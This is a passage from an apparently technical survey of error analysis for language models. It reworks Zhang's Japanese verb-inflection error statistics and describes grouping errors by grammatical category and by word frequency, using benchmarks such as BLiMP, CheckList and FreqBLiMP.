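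The unwanted doublings also fit a majority rule. Zhang's published examples are okitta for okita and, in the May removal paper, dekitta for dekita ("was able to"). Both lemmas end in -kiru, where doubling is more likely to be correct. Two examples are weak evidence, and JMdict's common verbs differ from Zhang's 3,958 verbs, which include many compounds. Still, a majority rule predicts both kinds of mistake and roughly how often they occur, without any assumption that gemination is hard to learn.

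Japanese speakers struggle with a similar task. Oseki, Sudo and colleagues (2019), in *Inverting and Modeling Morphological Inflection*, gave 39 native speakers invented verbs in the present tense and asked for the past. Only 48% of the answers matched the form that a rule-learning program rated most likely, and five earlier experiments had found between 32% and 63%. When the speakers were given the past and asked for the present, 72% matched. The 48% covers all the verb endings in the experiment, not just -eru. For invented verbs in -ru, though, the program rated its options almost equally likely. Its training lexicon of 1,269 verbs left out compounds, which may be why the odds were closer than in JMdict.

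Part of this error cluster therefore comes from the task. A model could learn Japanese inflection perfectly and still not know the class of a verb it sees for the first time in hiragana. Adding the kanji, the verb class or one more form of each verb to the input would test this.

### Recalculating the rates and ratios

Zhang plots type 4-2 error rates of 43% (16/37) for the pointer-generator model and 60% (22/37) for the lemma-split model. These rates divide the errors from five runs by the number of type 4-2 verbs in the whole dataset, but each run tested only a tenth of the data. Five average test sets would contain a total of 18.5 type 4-2 verbs, counting repeats. Dividing by 18.5 gives 86% for the pointer-generator model and an impossible 119% for the lemma-split model, so the test sets must have contained more of these verbs than average. The true error rates are probably well above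 the plotted ones, but they can't be calculated from the published totals.

The disparity ratios, 33.6 and 47.9, have the same fault, which is why the second exceeds its limit of about 33 (39 if only the 51 tabulated errors count). The lemma-split model made 22 errors on type 4-2 verbs, so its test sets must have contained at least 22 of them among roughly 1,980 items, or 1.11%. Its ratio can therefore be at most 43.1 / 1.11, or 39. If the runs had tested 37 such verbs, as the plotted rates imply, the ratios would be 16 and 23, which are still very large.

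In what Zhang calls the primary run, the two models' accuracies were 97.98% and 97.73%, which correspond to 8 and 9 errors in 396 verbs. *When Irregularity Helps* reports that two of the 8 errors and three of the 9 were on type 4-2 verbs. When Zhang removed both type 4-2 and iku from the data, the models scored 98.47% and 98.73%, and the only test-set size near 396 that can produce both figures is 393. If the rest of the test set stayed the same, the original test set contained exactly three type 4-2 verbs and did not include iku.

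The pointer-generator model got two of the three verbs wrong, and the lemma-split model got all three wrong. If the errors had fallen at random among the 396 verbs, the probability of a result at least that extreme would be about 0.001 for the first model and 0.000008 for the second. The exact 95% interval for the lemma-split model's error rate on these three verbs starts at 29%, compared with its overall error rate of 2.3%. These p-values are much larger than Zhang's pooled ones (3.6 × 10⁻²⁰ and 2.7 × 10⁻³¹), but still small enough to make random scatter an unlikely explanation.

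The seeds evidently did not all share one test set, since five passes over the same three verbs would allow at most 15 errors, and the totals are 16 and 22. Testing different verbs makes it more convincing that the errors cluster in type 4-2, but makes the results less useful for measuring the effect of changing only the seed.

Zhang had published another pair of figures for the first model in May, an error share of 15.8% and a ratio of 17.56. The table in that paper lists two errors out of eight, which is 25%. The September figures replace both, but the papers together contain three different error shares for one model.

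### Removing verbs from the data

To find out whether type 4-2 verbs also make the model worse at other verbs, Zhang trained both models on eight versions of the data: the full set, and every version made by removing one or more of type 4-1, type 4-2 and iku. Zhang removed the same verbs from the training and test data and ran each condition once.

The September paper reports that removing type 4-2 raised accuracy from 97.98% to 98.98% in the pointer-generator model and from 97.73% to 99.75% in the lemma-split model. Removing all the irregular verbs raised it to 98.95% in both. Zhang concludes that type 4-2, and not irregularity in general, is what disturbs learning, although the paper calls the evidence for the pointer-generator model weaker. Converted into errors, the results look like this:

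| Removed from the data | Verbs left in the test set | Errors, pointer-generator | Errors, lemma-split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 396 | 8 | 9 |
| Type 4-1 | 384 | 4 | 7 |
| Type 4-2 | 393 | 4 | 1 |
| iku | 396 | 5 | 5 |
| Types 4-1 and 4-2 | 381 | 4 | 1 |
| Type 4-1 and iku | 384 | 5 | 6 |
| Type 4-2 and iku | 393 | 6 | 5 |
| All three | 381 | 4 | 4 |

The pointer-generator model's accuracy is 98.98% with type 4-2 removed and 98.95% with all the irregular verbs removed. It makes four errors in both conditions, so the 0.03-point difference comes entirely from dividing four by 393 in the first case and by 381 in the second.

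Deleting verbs that a model gets wrong from the test set raises its score even without retraining. Zhang is therefore mistaken to argue that the comparison is fair because the test set loses the same verbs as the training set, so the differences reflect learning and "not differences in test set composition". Removing the three type 4-2 verbs from the test set alone leaves each model with six errors and an accuracy of 98.47%, a gain of 0.49 points for one and 0.74 for the other. Retraining could have contributed only the remaining improvement, from six errors to four in the pointer-generator model and from six to one in the lemma-split model.

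Removing the verb iku cut the errors from 8 to 5 and from 9 to 5, although it was not in the test set and was only one of about 3,960 examples. Two training runs on nearly identical data probably differ by three or four errors anyway, which would explain the drop better than the effect of a single verb. The spread between seeds supports this explanation, since the standard deviations of 0.65 and 0.82 points equal about 2.6 and 3.2 verbs, though some of that spread comes from the change of test verbs. All seven removals appear to help partly because Zhang compares each of them with the same full-data run, which may have been a poor one.

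A better comparison uses all eight conditions, which form four pairs that differ only in whether type 4-2 is present. The pointer-generator model made 22 errors over the four runs with type 4-2 in the data and 18 over the four without it. The lemma-split model made 27 with it and 11 without. When the conditions are paired by iku instead, the pointer-generator model made 20 errors both with and without it, and the lemma-split model made 18 with it and 20 without, so the apparent effect of iku disappears, as it should.

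The three type 4-2 test verbs in each of four runs could account for up to 12 errors. The pointer-generator model's total dropped by only four when type 4-2 was removed, which is no evidence that these verbs hurt the learning of others. Removing type 4-1 lowered that model's total by more, from 23 to 17, but it also removed 12 test verbs each time. The lemma-split model's drop of 16 leaves at least four errors unexplained, or one per run, which could reflect a real effect or luck. In the pair without iku, the lemma-split model made five errors both before and after type 4-2 was removed, and the pointer-generator model went from five to six.

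Removing type 4-2 would plausibly have some effect on other verbs, because every remaining verb in -eru follows one pattern, with no doubled consonant. But this could prevent only a few errors. Ichidan verbs produced only 9 and 10 errors in five runs, about two per run, and the known examples of unwanted doubling are in verbs in -iru, which have little to do with type 4-2. A fall from six errors to one would have to include verbs with no obvious connection to the ones removed.

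In May, Zhang had reported the pointer-generator model's accuracy without type 4-2 as 99.98%, a gain of 2.00 points that eliminated about 99% of the errors. That score is impossible on a test set of 393 verbs, where a single error lowers accuracy to 99.75%. The September paper gives 98.98%, which halves the gain. *When Irregularity Helps* also suggested that a moderate amount of irregularity may help learning, since models did better with types 4-1 and 4-3 than with regular verbs only. In the corrected figures, this rests on the lemma-split model, which made one error with those types included and four with regular verbs only. The pointer-generator model made four errors in both conditions.

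The experiment supports only a modest version of the "causal" claim. Removing type 4-2 verbs removes the errors on those verbs, and may prevent a few others in one of the two models. Zhang acknowledges that the experiment needs repeating with more training runs and that it doesn't separate the effect of these verbs' rarity from that of their structure. A better version would train each condition with many seeds, score every model on the same remaining verbs, and include a control that removes 37 ordinary verbs.

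### Two related models

Zhang describes the concentration of errors as robust "across architectures", but the two models are closely related, and it isn't entirely clear how closely. In May Zhang described the first as the official baseline of a 2020 competition, with standard attention, the usual way a Transformer weighs the parts of its input. In September Zhang described it as a Transformer with a copying mechanism. According to *SIGMORPHON 2020 Shared Task 0* (2020), the official neural baselines were a character-level Transformer and a model with a different form of attention, and neither was a pointer-generator, a type of model with a copying mechanism. Zhang's second model came from the neural baseline that Goldman and colleagues used in 2023, which was the same group's character-level Transformer. If the May description is right, the two models may have had essentially the same architecture.

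If the September description is right, they differ by one component. Singer and Kann (2020), in *The NYU-CUBoulder Systems for SIGMORPHON 2020 Task 0 and Task 2*, built a pointer-generator Transformer for the 2020 competition by adding a copying step to a plain one. At each position, the probability of writing character c is

P(c) = p × P_vocab(c) + (1 − p) × P_copy(c),

where p is the probability of generating a character instead of copying one. P_vocab is the plain Transformer's prediction, and P_copy is spread over the characters of the lemma. This is useful because most of an inflected form repeats the lemma. But P_copy is zero for any character that the lemma lacks, and しゃべる (shaberu) contains no っ. Copying can help a model reproduce しゃべ, while the decision to add っ still depends on the part that both models share.

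Singer and Kann found that copying helped in languages with fewer than 1,000 training examples, where a single pointer-generator model averaged 84.8% accuracy and the plain Transformer 83.9%. In languages with more data, the plain Transformer was slightly ahead, 90.2% to 89.8%. Zhang had about 3,170 training verbs, so there was little reason to expect the two designs to behave differently.

The second model is named after a way of dividing data, not an architecture. A lemma-split test puts all forms of a verb in either the training set or the test set, so a model can't see one form in training and another in the test. This matters when each verb has dozens of forms. In Zhang's data each verb has only one, so any division is automatically lemma-split.

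Agreement between these two models is only weak evidence about other architectures. The spelling argument applies more widely because it doesn't depend on the network. Any system that has to inflect an unfamiliar verb in -eru from hiragana alone lacks the same information, and does best overall by getting type 4-2 wrong. Large language models, which Zhang leaves to future work, are different because a model trained on ordinary Japanese text containing しゃべった doesn't have to work out the past tense of しゃべる from its spelling.

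## Sorting errors by linguistic category

In Zhang's study, grouping the test verbs by class showed which verbs the models got wrong, and sorting the 104 wrong answers by hand showed what was wrong with them. Researchers also write new test items that all depend on the same point of grammar.

### Regrouping the test items

Regrouping uses results that already exist, so it needs no further runs of the model. The analyst does the following:

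1. Choose a property, such as whether a verb is regular, and write a rule that assigns every item to a group.
2. Apply the rule to all the items, including those the model got right.
3. Count the items and the errors in each group.
4. Compare each group's error rate with the overall rate, allowing for chance.

Ma and Gao (2022), in *How do we get there?*, trained small Transformers to form English past tenses and tested them on 60 regular and 20 irregular verbs. All the versions trained on the full data got at least 93% of the regular verbs right, but none got more than 22% of the irregular ones. One basic version got 99% of the regular verbs and 4% of the irregular ones right, for an overall accuracy of 75% on this test set, where a quarter of the verbs are irregular. Only 4.5% of the full list of 4,039 verbs are irregular, so the same two rates would give an overall accuracy of about 95%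 on that list.

The property can also be a relation between the test item and the training set. In the usual inflection task, a system receives a lemma and a set of grammatical features, such as "past tense", and has to write the inflected form. Kodner, Payne and colleagues (2023), in *Morphological Inflection*, sorted test items by whether the lemma and the features had each occurred in training. Suppose the training set contains only "seeing" (see, present participle) and "sat" (sit, past). Four test items would then fall into four groups:

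| Test item | Lemma seen in training | Features seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| see, past | yes | yes |
| sit, non-finite form | yes | no |
| eat, past | no | yes |
| run, third person singular present | no | no |

Kodner and colleagues ran four systems, three of them neural, on six languages, and drew the data in three ways. In uniform sampling, the method most inflection competitions have used, every form in a database has the same chance of selection. Frequency-weighted sampling favours common forms. The third method deliberately fills about half the test set with unseen features. These are the results for the larger training sets:

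| Sampling | Test items with unseen features | Accuracy, seen features | Accuracy, unseen features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.8% | 80.0% | 55.6% |
| Frequency-weighted | 4.6% | 85.9% | 23.7% |
| Balanced | 50.1% | 86.2% | 35.5% |

Accuracy on seen features is nearly the same with frequency-weighted and balanced sampling. But when the accuracies in each row are weighted by their shares, overall accuracy is about 83% with frequency-weighted sampling and 61% with balanced sampling. With uniform sampling, perfect accuracy on unseen features would add only 1.7 points to overall accuracy. A uniform test set of 1,000 items also has only about 38 with unseen features, so the 95% interval for accuracy on those items is roughly ±16 points.

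The choice of property affects which errors an analyst finds. Whether the lemma had occurred in training made less than two points' difference on average, so an analyst who sorted the same items only by lemma would have found almost nothing. In 2022, Omer Goldman and others had reported a very large drop for unseen lemmas. Kodner and colleagues could not reproduce it, and suggest that differences in the data splits, the models or the uncontrolled overlap of features might explain the discrepancy.

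Some items with unseen features are unanswerable. For example, nobody could work out an irregular English past tense from the verb's other forms. But in Swahili and Turkish each feature corresponds roughly to one affix, so a new combination should often be predictable from its parts. The gap between seen and unseen features was still 39 points in Swahili and 52 in Turkish, compared with 36 in German. Missing information therefore can't explain all of the errors on unseen features, though it explains much of the Japanese cluster.

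Large language models also do worse on some categories than others. In *YallaMorph*, Reda, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 663,804 Arabic inflection items. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, got 51.9% right. For 12.9% of the items, the requested form does not exist, and the right answer is to say so. For example, *maktab* ("office") has no feminine, and adding the feminine ending produces the word for "library". GPT-5.4 got only 12.5% of these items right, so they account for about 23% of its errors.

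The size of this cluster depends on the scoring rule. Arabic writers usually leave out the marks for short vowels and doubled consonants. When Reda and colleagues ignored those marks in scoring the same answers, overall accuracy rose to 67.0%. Accuracy on the non-existent forms stayed at 12.5%, because a "no such form" answer has no vowels to mark, so those forms' share of all errors rose to 34%.

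"Nouns" is probably too broad a label for one cluster of GPT-5.4's errors. Without attached words such as prepositions and pronouns, the model got 46% of noun forms right and 82% of adjective forms. But nouns are the only words in the benchmark that can lack all the forms for one gender. Accuracy was 34% on words with only masculine forms, 40% on those with only feminine forms and 68% on words with a full set. Reda and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the non-existent forms.

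Sorting errors by category can also reveal a decline that a rise in overall accuracy hides. *Hybrid Neural-LLM Pipeline for Morphological Glossing in Endangered Language Documentation* (2026) describes a system that labels morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words, in Jungar Tuvan. A small neural network correctly labelled 92.3% of 168 grammatical morphemes but only 47.9% of 213 lexical ones, which carry meanings such as "horse" or "run". Adding a large language model raised overall accuracy from about 67% to 76% and lexical accuracy to 68.2%, but lowered grammatical accuracy to 86.6%.

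### Classifying the wrong answers by hand

Regrouping shows where a model fails, but somebody has to read the outputs to see how it fails. The analyst collects all the wrong answers or a random sample of them, defines the types of mistake, and decides which type takes priority when an answer fits several. Ideally, two people then label the answers independently and compare their labels.

The best-known example in inflection is from 2019. Gorman, McCarthy and colleagues (2019), in *Weird Inflects but OK*, studied the two top systems from a 2017 competition, whose accuracies averaged 95.3% and 95.1% over 52 languages. They classified every error the systems made on 1,000 test items in each of twelve languages, 1,701 errors in all. They had dropped several other languages that produced too few errors, so the sample leans towards difficult ones. Annotators worked through four types in this order:

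1. **Target errors:** the gold label is wrong, or it omits another correct form.
2. **Silly errors:** the answer has no linguistic explanation. One system cut the German word for "pesticide", *Schädlingsbekämpfungsmittel*, to *Schädlingsbekämpfungsmit*.
3. **Allomorphy errors:** the answer follows a pattern that exists in the language but is wrong for this word, such as German *saufte* for *soff* ("drank").
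4. **Spelling errors:** the form is right except for a spelling convention, such as "disentered" for "disenterred".

Allomorphy errors were the most common type, with 937 cases compared to 126 spelling errors and 96 silly errors, so most of the systems' mistakes were plausible.

Two annotators labelled the errors in three of the languages. They agreed on 95% of cases in Dutch and 86% in English and Spanish. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between 0.86 and 0.91. This is good agreement, but these languages had only 25 to 32 errors per system, and few of those were target errors. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how reliably annotators would judge the languages with the most faulty gold labels.

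The two systems often failed on the same words. The share of errors common to both ranged from 24% in English to 84% in Dutch. Two systems that each made about 30 errors at random in 1,000 items would share about one. The actual systems shared about a dozen in English, so even the lowest overlap was far above chance.

Classifying a category's errors by hand can show that their main cause is not the one the category's name suggests. In the Arabic benchmark, GPT-5.4 got 57.4% of plain words right but only 48.8% of words with clitics, which are short elements such as "and" or "her" that Arabic attaches to a word. Reda and colleagues read 100 wrong answers for words with clitics and found a faulty clitic sequence in only four. In 39 the only fault was in the vowel marks, and another 39 had a wrong stem or ending. The clitics mainly made it harder for the model to get the rest of the word right.

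Reading only the errors can also suggest a cluster that isn't there. In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) asked ten people with experience of question-answering systems to analyse BiDAF, a 2016 model that finds answers in a passage of text. Four of them suspected that it was easily distracted and would, for example, pick the wrong person from the passage when asked for a person. The 192 errors like this, 5.7% of the total, seem to support the idea.

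BiDAF was exactly right on 79% of the questions whose passages contained a possible distractor, compared with 68% of questions overall, so questions with distractors were easier for it than average. Wu and colleagues then took all 192 cases where the model had wrongly chosen a distractor and replaced that name or number with a meaningless symbol. The model switched to the right answer in 48% of them, moved to another wrong answer in 29% and chose the same place in the text in 23%. Distractors therefore caused some of the errors, even though errors did not cluster in questions with distractors.

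### When the fault is in the gold data

Gorman and colleagues attribute nearly a quarter of errors to faulty test items, which they call target errors, but their tables imply a higher share. They count each of the 306 faulty items once, even if both systems failed on it. Subtracting the other three error types from each system's total leaves 274 and 268 target errors, or 32% of the 1,701 errors combined.

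Latin, Hungarian and Romanian contain 256 of the 306 faulty items. Most of the faults arose when a program copied inflection tables from Wiktionary, the online dictionary, into UniMorph, the database that supplied the competition:

- **Latin** distinguishes long vowels from short ones, and modern editions mark the long ones. *Malus* means "unpleasant" and *mālus* means "apple tree". The program removed the marks from the lemmas but left them in the inflected forms, so systems had to guess which vowels were long.
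- **Hungarian** forms had the wrong case labels. The database gives *lagúnák* ("lagoons") as an accusative plural, but it is the nominative. A system that writes the true accusative, *lagúnákat*, gets no credit.
- **Romanian** tables have a heading that means "definite articulation", and the program recorded the heading as a word form.

In Latin, the label is arguably right and the problem is in the input, which is missing its vowel marks. Hiragana similarly hides the class of a Japanese verb, but Zhang chose hiragana deliberately, while the Latin vowel marks were deleted unintentionally.

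The effect on a comparison of languages is large. These are the errors of the top-ranked system per 1,000 items, for the six languages where it made the most:

| Language | All errors | On faulty items | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | 187 | 109 | 78 |
| Hungarian | 136 | 77 | 59 |
| Romanian | 109 | 44 | 65 |
| Russian | 84 | 6 | 78 |
| Polish | 72 | 4 | 68 |
| German | 70 | 3 | 67 |

Latin, Hungarian and Romanian look like the system's three weakest languages. But without the errors on faulty items, Latin has as many errors as Russian, and Hungarian has fewer than German.

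The usual statistical safeguards would not reveal this problem, because the excess of errors in Latin is far too large to be chance and would appear again in fresh Latin items from the same database. Testing another model doesn't help much either. Both systems failed on 236 of the 306 faulty items (77%), while the published overlap figures imply that they shared only about half of their other failures. Agreement between models can therefore be a sign of bad labels and help to find them. For example, both systems produced *progestiinittä*, a correct form of the Finnish word for progestin that was counted as an error because the database lacks it.

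The low scores on French took longer to explain. No system in the 2023 competition (Goldman and colleagues) got more than 77.7% of French forms right, although French is well documented and has plenty of data. In *Ye Olde French*, Kezerian, Wyner and colleagues (2024) found that 1,564 of the 7,535 "French" verbs in the database, about a fifth, were Old or Middle French. When they retrained two systems on data without these verbs, a neural network's accuracy rose from 71.4% to about 84%, and a rule-based system's rose from 83.2% to about 94%.

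Part of that gain comes from removing hard items, as in Zhang's removal experiment. The old verbs made up 280 of the 2,000 items that Kezerian and colleagues scored. Based on their error counts, removing these items without retraining would have raised the neural network's accuracy to only about 75% and the rule-based system's to about 87%.

The old verbs also made the systems worse at handling modern ones. Old French endings on modern verbs made up 13% of the neural network's errors and 23% of the rule-based system's. The gold labels for these items are right, so correcting the test set would not remove the errors; the training data has to change too. Retraining probably accounts for much of the remaining gain, but the new data sets also differed in size and in which forms they included, so the results don't show exactly how much.

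Kezerian and colleagues found the old verbs because they knew French well, and they doubt that French is the only language in the database with such problems. An analyst who finds a cluster should have someone who knows the language read the failed items before attributing the errors to the model.

### Building items for one phenomenon

Sometimes a test set has too few examples of a linguistic category, and it is easier to write new ones. For language models, the standard method is to use minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one respect and of which only one is acceptable. A language model assigns a probability to any sequence of words, so the test is whether the acceptable sentence gets the higher probability. This doesn't require question answering or knowledge of grammatical terms.

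*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs, called paradigms, grouped into 12 grammatical phenomena. The researchers wrote a template for each paradigm, and a program filled it with suitable words from a vocabulary of over 3,000. The scores below are for GPT-2, a leading model at the time, and for individual people who chose between the same kinds of sentences. Guessing would score 50%.

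| Phenomenon | Acceptable | Unacceptable | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| Polarity items | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. | 78.9% | 88.1% |
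| Islands | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? | 70.6% | 84.9% |
| All 12 phenomena | | | 81.5% | 88.6% |

Polarity items are words such as "ever" that need a negative or similar context, and islands are parts of a sentence from which a question word cannot move. People also found islands relatively hard, so the fair measure of GPT-2's weakness there is the 14-point gap between its accuracy and human accuracy.

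Even these categories can be too broad. Within the phenomenon that covers question words and the gaps they leave, models did well when the unacceptable sentence lacked a necessary gap but badly when it contained a forbidden one. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) report in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* that models still score almost perfectly on some phenomena and below chance on others. A small model they trained scored 20.9% on one paradigm about "only" and polarity items, preferring the unacceptable sentence in nearly four out of five of the 1,000 pairs, which is too often to be explained by guessing.

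Templates control what differs between the two sentences, but *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's templated sentences as structurally repetitive and often implausible. Warstadt and colleagues had already addressed the implausibility, noting that it affects both sentences equally. The repetition matters more because, as with Qiu's mathematics problems, 1,000 variants of one template can carry much less information than 1,000 independent items.

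The labels can be wrong here as well. Warstadt and colleagues had 20 people judge five pairs from each paradigm. They kept a paradigm if the majority agreed with the intended answer on at least four of the five, and rejected two paradigms. This check is good at catching a template that mislabels every pair, but not one that mislabels pairs occasionally. If a fifth of a paradigm's pairs had bad labels, the paradigm would still pass 74% of the time, even if the judges spotted every bad label they saw.

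Human judges are slow and expensive, so some researchers would like language models to check benchmark pairs instead. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tests this on 348 BLiMP pairs and 1,693 Quebec French pairs with individual human judgments, and finds that the benchmarks become easier. The paper points out that the models doing the checking belong to the same family as the models under test. If both make the same kinds of errors, the checkers will tend to throw out the pairs that would have exposed them.

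Benchmarks don't cover the same range of grammar in every language. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) has more than 128,000 minimal pairs in 101 languages, but all of them test subject-verb agreement. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) includes agreement only as a control, because current models already handle it well. A high score on an agreement benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model handles the rest of a language's grammar.

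For tasks other than choosing between sentences, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method they borrowed from software testing. The tester lists capabilities that the task requires, such as handling negation, names or word order, and writes up to three kinds of test for each:

- A **minimum functionality test** is a set of simple items with known answers. The template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" produces sentences such as "I didn't love the food", which a program that rates opinions should call negative. Google's commercial program failed on 76.4% of the items in this test.
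- An **invariance test** makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another in a complaint about an airline.
- A **directional test** makes a change that should move the answer one way. Adding "You are lame" to a message should not make its rating more positive.

The last two don't need gold labels, because they compare the model's answers before and after the change.

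Ribeiro and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, after training it to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. It was 91.3% accurate on the standard data. But it failed on 98.6% of pairs like "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?", which mean the same thing, and on 100% of pairs like "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?", which don't. A model that relied on the order of the names would fail both tests, while one that always gave the same answer would fail only one. Overall accuracy can still be high if such pairs are rare in the standard data.

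A model may fail a test for reasons other than the capability the test is named for. On a test listed under negation, RoBERTa, this time trained to classify sentiment, failed on 95.4% of sentences like "This aircraft is not private", which should count as neutral. But it also failed on 81.8% of neutral sentences without a negation, such as "The company is Australian". Its training data had only positive and negative labels, and Ribeiro and colleagues counted an answer as neutral if the model's probability for "positive" was between one third and two thirds. Most of the failures on the negation test therefore come from trouble with neutral sentences in general. To isolate one capability, a test needs a matching set of items that differ only in whether they require it.

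### Choosing categories after seeing the errors

An analyst who has already read the errors can define a category to fit them. A vague category like "long questions" allows this, since the analyst can try cutoffs of 10, 15 and 20 words and report the one that gives the highest error rate.

Even careful people can interpret a vaguely defined error category in very different ways. Wu and colleagues asked ten participants to recreate the group of answers with imprecise boundaries from a published error analysis. One participant counted answers that were off by at most two words at either end, and another counted answers that overlapped heavily with the correct one. The participants' groups covered from 13.8% to 45.2% of the model's errors, yet the participants were very confident that they had matched the original.

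Fixing the categories beforehand removes this freedom. The number of comparisons is then known, so corrections for multiple testing work as intended, and the same rule sorts right and wrong answers. Kodner and colleagues' four groups, for example, follow from the training set, which leaves no boundary to adjust. Reda and colleagues labelled every word before testing, with a fixed order of priority for words that fitted several stem types. Ribeiro and colleagues' published tables, by contrast, contain a selection of tests, and every example in them is one that at least one model failed. They show that the failures exist, but not how common such failures are across all the tests one might write.

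Choosing categories in advance misses those nobody would have expected, such as "verbs from medieval French". It also doesn't correct bad labels. A reasonable compromise is to read some of the errors without preset categories, write an exact rule for any category they suggest, and then test that rule on new items.

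## Sorting errors by frequency

A computer can count how often something occurs, so sorting errors by frequency takes less judgment than sorting them by grammar. The analyst still has to decide what to count, which texts to count it in, and what frequency separates common from rare.

### Why most words are rare

In any long text, a few words occur constantly and most occur hardly at all. The linguist George Kingsley Zipf (1902–1950) described this with a simple formula. If r is a word's rank in the list from most to least common, its frequency is about

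f(r) = C / r,

where C depends on the text. The second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often. In a text that followed the formula exactly and contained 100,000 different words, the 100 most common would make up 43% of the text. The rarest 50,000 would together make up less than 6%, so a model could fail on half the vocabulary and still get 94% of the running words right.

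Nobody has settled why the pattern arises. Lestrade (2017), in *Unzipping Zipf's law*, proposes that grammar and meaning produce it together. Word classes differ greatly in size, so a handful of articles occur about as often in total as thousands of nouns, and general words fit more situations than specific ones. In Lestrade's computer model, neither factor was enough to produce the pattern alone. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) describes a less interesting derivation, in which a monkey typing at random, spaces included, produces a few common short "words" and many rare long ones. But random typing would make all words of the same length about equally common, which isn't true of real words.

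### Which frequency to count

"Rare" can refer to several different things:

| What to count | Example |
|---|---|
| A word form | "walked" |
| A lemma | "walk", "walks", "walked" and "walking" together |
| An inflectional pattern | all verbs that change like "sing" and "sang" |
| A fact | documents that mention both Dante and Florence |

A common word can follow a rare pattern. *Shaberu* ("to chat") is an everyday Japanese verb, but few of the verbs in Zhang's dataset share its pattern. Each verb appeared only once in that dataset, so the errors came from the rare pattern rather than from rare words.

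A rare form can also belong to a common lemma. In *LongTail-Swap*, Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) tested how small language models handle words that occurred only a few times in their training text. They dropped a word if adding the counts of its inflections moved it out of its frequency range, since a common singular makes its rare plural much more familiar. In *Zipf's Law for Word Frequencies*, Corral, Boleda and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2015) found that Zipf's law holds for both forms and lemmas in long literary texts, so the shape of a frequency curve doesn't show which of the two a researcher counted.

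Facts can be obscure even when their subject is famous, as many facts about Florence are. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. When fewer than five documents mentioned both, the number that mentioned only one of them no longer predicted accuracy.

Frequencies are best counted in the model's own training data, but the developers of leading models rarely publish it, so researchers use substitutes such as general word-frequency lists or Wikipedia page views. These can put items in roughly the right order. When Kandpal and colleagues counted the same trivia facts in five text collections, the rank correlations between collections were 0.87 to 0.97. Substitutes are less reliable for the rarest items. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) uses a list of 429 rare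 English words, and the frequency tool wordfreq gave six of them a value of zero, as it can for a made-up word.

### How the bins change the picture

Analysts usually count on a logarithmic scale, because the step from one occurrence to ten matters more than the step from 1,001 to 1,010. One such scale is the Zipf value:

Zipf value = 3 + log₁₀(occurrences per million words).

A word that occurs once per million words has a value of 3, and one that occurs ten times has a value of 4. The analyst divides the scale into ranges, called bins, and calculates the error rate in each.

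Narrow bins may contain too few items, so Kandpal and colleagues left out any bin with fewer than 500 questions. Wide bins can make a difference look smaller. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorts people, places and other entities into three popularity groups and tests 200 from each. The recall of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (the share of the known facts that it produced) was 34% in both the least popular and middle groups and 47% in the most popular. Merging the middle group with the least popular would leave a gap of 13 points, but merging it with the most popular would reduce the gap to about 7.

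The cutoff for "rare" also varies between studies. *TailNLG* (2026) treats about the least documented 80% of entities as rare, while Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use only the least visited 20% of Wikipedia pages. Two studies can therefore report very different gaps between "common" and "rare" for the same model.

Frequency bins can also differ in the grammatical phenomena they contain. Algayres and colleagues sorted the sentence pairs of BLiMP, the minimal-pair benchmark, by how often their rarest critical word occurred in the training text. They did this for models trained on 10 million words and for models trained on 100 million. Accuracy rose with frequency for the first group (rank correlation 0.89) but hardly at all for the second (0.29), and they attribute the weaker correlation to uneven bins. By the larger corpus's counts, two thirds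 of the 67,000 pairs are in the top bin, and only 919 have a critical word with fewer than eight occurrences. Islands and polarity items, two of the harder phenomena, make up 54% of those 919 pairs but only 10% of the top bin, so a gap in accuracy between these bins could come from the grammar instead of the frequency.

### The same grammar with rarer words

White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, published in September 2026, avoid this problem by keeping the grammar fixed. They rebuilt all 67 BLiMP contrasts at three frequency levels, with 1,000 sentence pairs per contrast, or 67,000 pairs per level. Only the nouns, verbs and adjectives differ between levels. In these examples, the second verb is wrong because it can't form a passive:

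| Level | Zipf values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 3.5–5.5 | Andrea isn't avoided / responded by Irene. |
| Rare | 2.4–3.2 | All fitters are lauded / toiled by most laymen. |
| Very rare | 1.2–2.2 | These enterprisers were lugged / lolled by the gasman. |

A word at the bottom of the lowest range occurs about once in 60 million words. The Zipf values are for the exact word form in the sentence, not its lemma.

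White and Arase tested seven base models, which have only learned to continue text, and three instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests. They scored every pair in three ways:

1. **Sentence probability:** the standard BLiMP comparison of the two sentences' total probabilities.
2. **Probability in a template:** the same comparison, but each sentence follows the statement "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable."
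3. **Yes/No:** the prompt asks whether each sentence is acceptable, and the model is right if it gives "Yes" a higher probability for the acceptable one.

| Model | Sentence probability: common | Very rare | Yes/No: common | Very rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 78.3% | 76.4% | 56.4% | 49.4% |
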